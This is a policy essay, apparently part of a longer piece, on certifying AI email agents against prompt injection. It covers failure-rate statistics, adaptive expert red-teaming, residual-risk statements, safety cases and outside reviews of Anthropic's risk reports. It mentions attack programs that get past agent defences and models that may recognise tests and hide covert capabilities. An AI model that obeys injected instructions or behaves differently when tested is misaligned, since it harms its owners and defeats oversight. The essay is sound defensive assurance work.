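Grades 3 and 4 have the same maximum failure rate. Raising the number of tests from 30,000 to 300,000 would mostly add variants of known ideas, whereas more expert-days might turn up new ones. In his textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the security engineer Ross Anderson reduces assurance to whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system. At an assumed $2,000 a day, 120 expert-days cost $240,000, which is in the price range of a Common Criteria evaluation.

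Thirty thousand independent tests are hard to obtain. Gray Swan's public competition produced an average of about 20,900 attempts per model, from roughly 145 people each. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 20,900 attempts were equivalent to only about 700 independent tests, enough for Grade 1. With a correlation of 0.01, they were equivalent to about 8,600, enough for Grade 2. The laboratory should therefore estimate the correlation and publish the effective number of tests. A Grade 3 test set would need many more authors than a single competition attracts.

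A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good products. An agent that fails once in 50,000 attempts on average has only a 55% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. The laboratory can instead run 77,600 tests and allow up to three failures, which supports the same limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as it chooses this plan before seeing any results. The same agent would pass this version 93% of the time.

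The repeated tries are meant to catch agents like agent A. An agent that fails on average once in 50,000 attempts, regardless of the message, would fail about six times in the 300,000 runs that Grade 3 requires, unless its maker turned off random sampling in the evaluated configuration.

### What a fruitless search shows

In the adaptive test, experts look for an injection that works at least once in ten fresh runs, since the attempt limit allows about ten tries a day. Suppose they find such attacks at a steady average rate. If they search for T expert-days and find none, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that

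average time to a working attack ≥ T / 3.

Applying the rule of three to days instead of messages gives two thirds of a day for Grade 1, about three days for Grade 2, 13 for Grade 3 and 40 for Grade 4.

On the Common Criteria's points table, an attack that takes an expert thirteen working days scores 6 points for expertise and 4 for taking more than two weeks. The total of 10 is the minimum for AVA_VAN.1 and 2. An attack that takes an expert forty working days scores 6 + 7 = 13, which still meets only those two levels. Grades 1 and 2 fall below the Common Criteria's minimum, so a scheme could offer them only outside that framework.

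The assumption of a steady rate is rough. It fits the pace of successes in Gray Swan's competition, but two experts with similar habits may spend 40 days missing what a third would notice in an hour. Attackers also outnumber testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving testers extra advantages because a real attacker may put in much more effort. The row on access follows this advice. The attacker in the requirement never sees the weights, but testers who do may find in a month what would take outsiders much longer. The paper also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots.

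The email agent's attempt limit complicates the search, because the testers would keep triggering it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a solution for a similar problem with account bans. The developer in its example tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban. For the email agent, the added time would be small, since the attacker can practise on a private copy first.

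### How current products would fare

Nobody has published results for this exact set of tests, but existing figures allow a rough estimate. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs with the injection safeguards off. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound is about 0.15%, which meets the Grade 1 limit and narrowly misses the Grade 2 limit. The runs covered only 1,804 different attacks, and counting each attack once raises the bound to about 0.6%, which is still within Grade 1.

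The result of the adaptive test is harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's testers took several hours to find the universal jailbreak. It concerned harmful requests rather than injections, but a product that resisted injections for only that long would fail even Grade 1. At Grade 3, testers may train an attack program on the agent itself. The newer version of Shade had less access than that and still beat Fable 5.1 in most coding scenarios, even with Fable's safeguards on.

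Most agents on sale today would therefore probably earn Grade 1 or no grade at all. That is a reasonable starting point for a scale meant to last. Buyers would also know from such a result that the agent's refusals are not yet reliable enough to justify letting it send mail.

### A residual-risk statement

A grade is too short to tell buyers which risks remain, so the certificate needs a *residual-risk statement*. For an invented product that has earned Grade 3, it could read:

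A graded certificate for refusals would have to state which version was tested, how often it failed, and what the tests covered. For example, a certificate for an email agent might cover only version 4.2, with the listed model build, system prompt, tools and settings, and random sampling off, and expire six months after issue. It would report that the agent refused all 30,000 independent test messages, which means, with 95% confidence, that it obeys at most 1 in 10,000 messages of the tested kinds. If customers' agents receive a million such messages a day, up to 100 may succeed daily. The certificate would describe the test set as 1,500 messages for each of 20 listed techniques, in English, Spanish and Mandarin, in the body of an email. It would list as untested any instructions in images, audio, attachments or other languages, attacks spread over several messages, and harmful requests from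 the owner. It would also report that two experts with access to the model's reasoning and classifier scores searched for 20 working days each and found no working attack, and warn that anyone who does find one may be able to use it on every customer's agent. Finally, it would report that the agent wrongly declined 3 of 1,000 legitimate requests, for a wrongful refusal rate of at most 0.8% with 95% confidence.

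The figure of 100 failures a day is an upper limit, not a forecast. It comes from multiplying 1,000,000 daily attempts by a failure rate of 1/10,000, and amounts to as many as 36,500 failures a year. An agent that fails once in about 43,000 attempts, or about 23 times a day, would have a 50% chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a failure. The true number of failures could also be zero.

Under the same limit, a single owner who receives one injected message a day has at most a 3.6% chance of a successful attack within a year. A home user may accept that risk. A bank whose 100,000 employees each receive one such message a day would have to expect up to ten successful attacks daily. The statement should give the rate per attempt so that buyers can calculate their own risk.

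The policy check reduces the damage further. If it blocks the action the attacker wants in nine cases out of ten, at most 10 of the 100 daily failures do any harm, and those ten are mostly misleading replies and summaries. The maker shouldn't include this reduction in the failure rate, because the share blocked depends on attackers' aims, which they can change once they learn what the check blocks.

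With 1,500 clean tests of each technique, the laboratory can only bound each technique's failure rate at 0.2%. An attacker who used a single technique for all million daily messages could succeed up to 2,000 times a day, and this would still be consistent with the test results. A buyer who expects one kind of attack should use that figure.

### The argument behind the statement

The statement depends on several assumptions that the test results can't establish. Engineers who build dangerous systems set out these kinds of assumptions in a *safety case*, a structured argument that breaks one broad claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

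Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an invented developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of such harm above a threshold T. To support this claim, testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. The developer then uses a model of attackers to convert those curves into risk, by comparing the time an attempt takes with the time novices are willing to spend. This conversion fills a gap in current methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that testing can measure how hard it is to get past safeguards, but that nobody has settled how to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

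For the email agent, suppose an expert who charges $1,000 a day needs 13 days to find a working injection, for a total of $13,000. That is too much to spend on one ordinary person's bank letters, but spread over a million mailboxes it is 1.3 cents each, which many criminals would gladly pay. The value of the search therefore depends on how many customers run the same version, so the statement should also disclose that number if the maker is willing to publish it.

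Five claims adapted from the misuse case would support the email agent's statement:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test messages resemble real attacks | Messages from reported incidents and competitions | A new technique |
| The testers are at least as able as the attackers | Their record, access and pay | Attackers with far more time |
| The agent behaves in the test as it does in use | The same injections in real mailboxes, with the owners' consent | A model that recognises the test |
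| Customers run what the laboratory tested | Checksums, or version identifiers for hosted models | An operator who edits the system prompt |
| The maker repairs a broken safeguard in time | A timed drill | A weakness that takes months of retraining to remove |

The last claim needs the most attention. Clymer and colleagues require a forecast of the risk one month ahead, including the case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working, because they assume the developer may need a month to respond. Suppose someone publishes an injection that always works on the email agent, and 1% of the million daily attackers copy it. Then 10,000 attacks would succeed each day, or 300,000 in a month. At the certified failure rate of 1 in 10,000, at most 3,000 attacks would have succeeded that month. Cutting the repair time from a month to a day would prevent far more attacks than cutting the failure rate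 to 1 in 100,000.

The laboratory could measure repair time by giving the maker an injection that worked in its own search, or against a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, and timing how long the maker takes to deliver a fix that also stops reworded versions. The developer in the misuse case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. A maker who did the same for injections would change the certified version every day, so the scheme would need the quick comparison tests for updates.

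### What happened when an outsider checked a risk statement

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind, and outsiders have begun to check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

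In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they relied mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

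Similarly, the email agent might forward no bank letters in 30,000 tests because it is bad at finding them in a full mailbox. That result would be correct only until the maker improved the search tool. The laboratory can check for this by having the owner request each forbidden action. A test message counts toward the 30,000 only if the agent can carry out the same action for the owner.

The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a buyer who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about it.

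Anthropic then improved access, announcing in mid-October that six METR staff would get nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But wider access also brought more confidential material. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

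A certificate for refusals could use the same arrangement. The maker may have good reasons to withhold the text of a working attack or the design of a classifier, but it should not be able to withhold test counts, failures, tester effort or the list of untested attacks. The laboratory should publish a list of everything it left out and say whether the grade depends on each item.

Outside reviewers can also disagree with part of a statement and accept the rest. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A laboratory that can only pass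 or fail a product cannot report either finding. If it gave a separate verdict on each of the five claims, it could accept the failure rate and reject the claim about repair time.

These reviews do not replace monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reader's commentary on the August report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier. From Grade 2 upward, the scheme requires daily planted injections, partly to catch a control that has stopped working without anyone noticing. These injections might have shortened such a gap to days.

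### False precision

A critic could say that "1 in 10,000" sounds like a measured property of the agent, when it depends on the messages the laboratory happened to write. Two honest laboratories could get different figures for the same product, so a vaguer label might mislead fewer people.

Numbers of this kind are a normal part of assurance, though. Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way, which can be based on evidence such as failure statistics, breach reports and insurance claims. A vague label only hides the problem, because somebody still has to decide how many failures are too many.

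The scheme can limit the damage by setting its limits only at powers of ten and always printing the failure rate with the tester effort. A buyer who reads "1 in 10,000 on the test messages, and probably at least 13 days' work for an expert" has two imperfect figures that can be wrong in different ways. If the agent later proves easy to attack, the scheme can compare both figures with what happened and correct the tests. The objection still partly applies at Grades 3 and 4, where the effective number of tests depends on an estimated correlation. A scheme that can't estimate that correlation credibly should not award those grades.

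### Training to the test

Makers will train their agents on whatever they expect the laboratory to use. This can benefit customers, for example if the list of 20 techniques includes encoded instructions and the maker teaches the agent to ignore them. It becomes a problem when the agent learns to recognise the laboratory's particular wording.

Keeping the test messages secret is the usual defence, but it works badly for hosted models because the laboratory has to send the messages to the provider's servers, where the provider could keep them. The laboratory should therefore use each message for one certification only and publish it afterwards as practice material. Each Grade 3 certificate would then need at least 30,000 new independent messages, which are expensive to write, although several products tested in the same week could share a set.

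The laboratory can also measure the effect. Suppose the agent fails on none of 3,000 messages that the laboratory published last year, but on 30 of 3,000 new ones that use the same techniques. Its failure rate on new messages is about 1%, and the clean result on the old ones is mostly due to memorization. The certificate should use only the new messages, and the statement should show both results.

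Attack programs also need to be kept up to date. A laboratory that kept using the older version of the Shade attack program would have kept reporting good results for Claude Opus 5, even though the newer version easily got past its defenses. The expert testers should be free to choose their tools, and the scheme should not announce those tools in advance.

### Who pays the laboratory

Under the Common Criteria, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. In *Certification and evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria warn that certification can become "security theatre", meant to reassure customers or regulators. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) treat the laboratory's conflict of interest as a structural problem. As Patel recounts, their main example is the PIN-entry device with the paperclip flaw, because the people who relied on its certificate never got to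 see the certification report.

A weak certification scheme can attract the wrong customers, because a seal that is easy to get is worth most to those with something to hide. Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, describe "test-shopping" under the Common Criteria and report a study by Edelman of TRUSTe, which sold seals of approval to websites. Edelman found that 5.4% of sites with a seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites.

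Refusals make this problem worse because the adaptive test depends heavily on effort that nobody else can see. Suppose an expert takes five days on average to find a working attack on an agent. Testers who work hard for 40 days will almost certainly find one, but testers who put in a tenth of that effort over the same period will find none 45% of the time. Both reports will list 40 expert-days.

The scheme could assign the laboratory by lot and collect a fixed fee from the maker, so that a strict laboratory loses no business. It could pay testers a bonus for each working attack, and require laboratories to register every test before it starts and publish the ones they abandon. It could also occasionally send each laboratory an agent with a deliberate weakness, without telling the laboratory, and stop accepting work from laboratories that miss the weakness. A second laboratory could repeat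 the adaptive test on a random tenth of certified products.

These measures cost money, and assignment by lot requires several laboratories with comparable skills. Few organisations can attack a frontier model competently today, and some of them also work for the developers. At first, a government institute might have to do the adaptive testing for Grades 3 and 4 itself.

### Buyers who read one word

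Patel observes that an evaluation produces far more knowledge than its certificate conveys, because the certificate records only "certified" or not. Patel lists graded verdicts and machine-readable claims as possible remedies, but leaves open whether purchasing departments would read them.

Many buyers probably wouldn't read a certificate's statement. Grades still help, because a purchasing rule can require "Grade 3 or higher" as easily as "certified", and the person who writes the rule has to read the statement only once. The scheme can also forbid makers to advertise a certificate without its grade and expiry date, so that they can't call a Grade 1 drafting assistant simply "certified".

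Software can read the rest of the statement if the scheme publishes it in machine-readable form. The operator's system can then check the agent's configuration against the statement automatically, switch off the sending tool when the certificate no longer applies, and warn the operator when somebody connects a source that the laboratory did not test, such as attachments. These checks would catch an outdated or altered agent even if nobody read the certificate, but they wouldn't prevent a bad purchase. A company whose customers send most of their instructions as scanned letters needs someone to notice, before signing the contract, that images are on the untested list.
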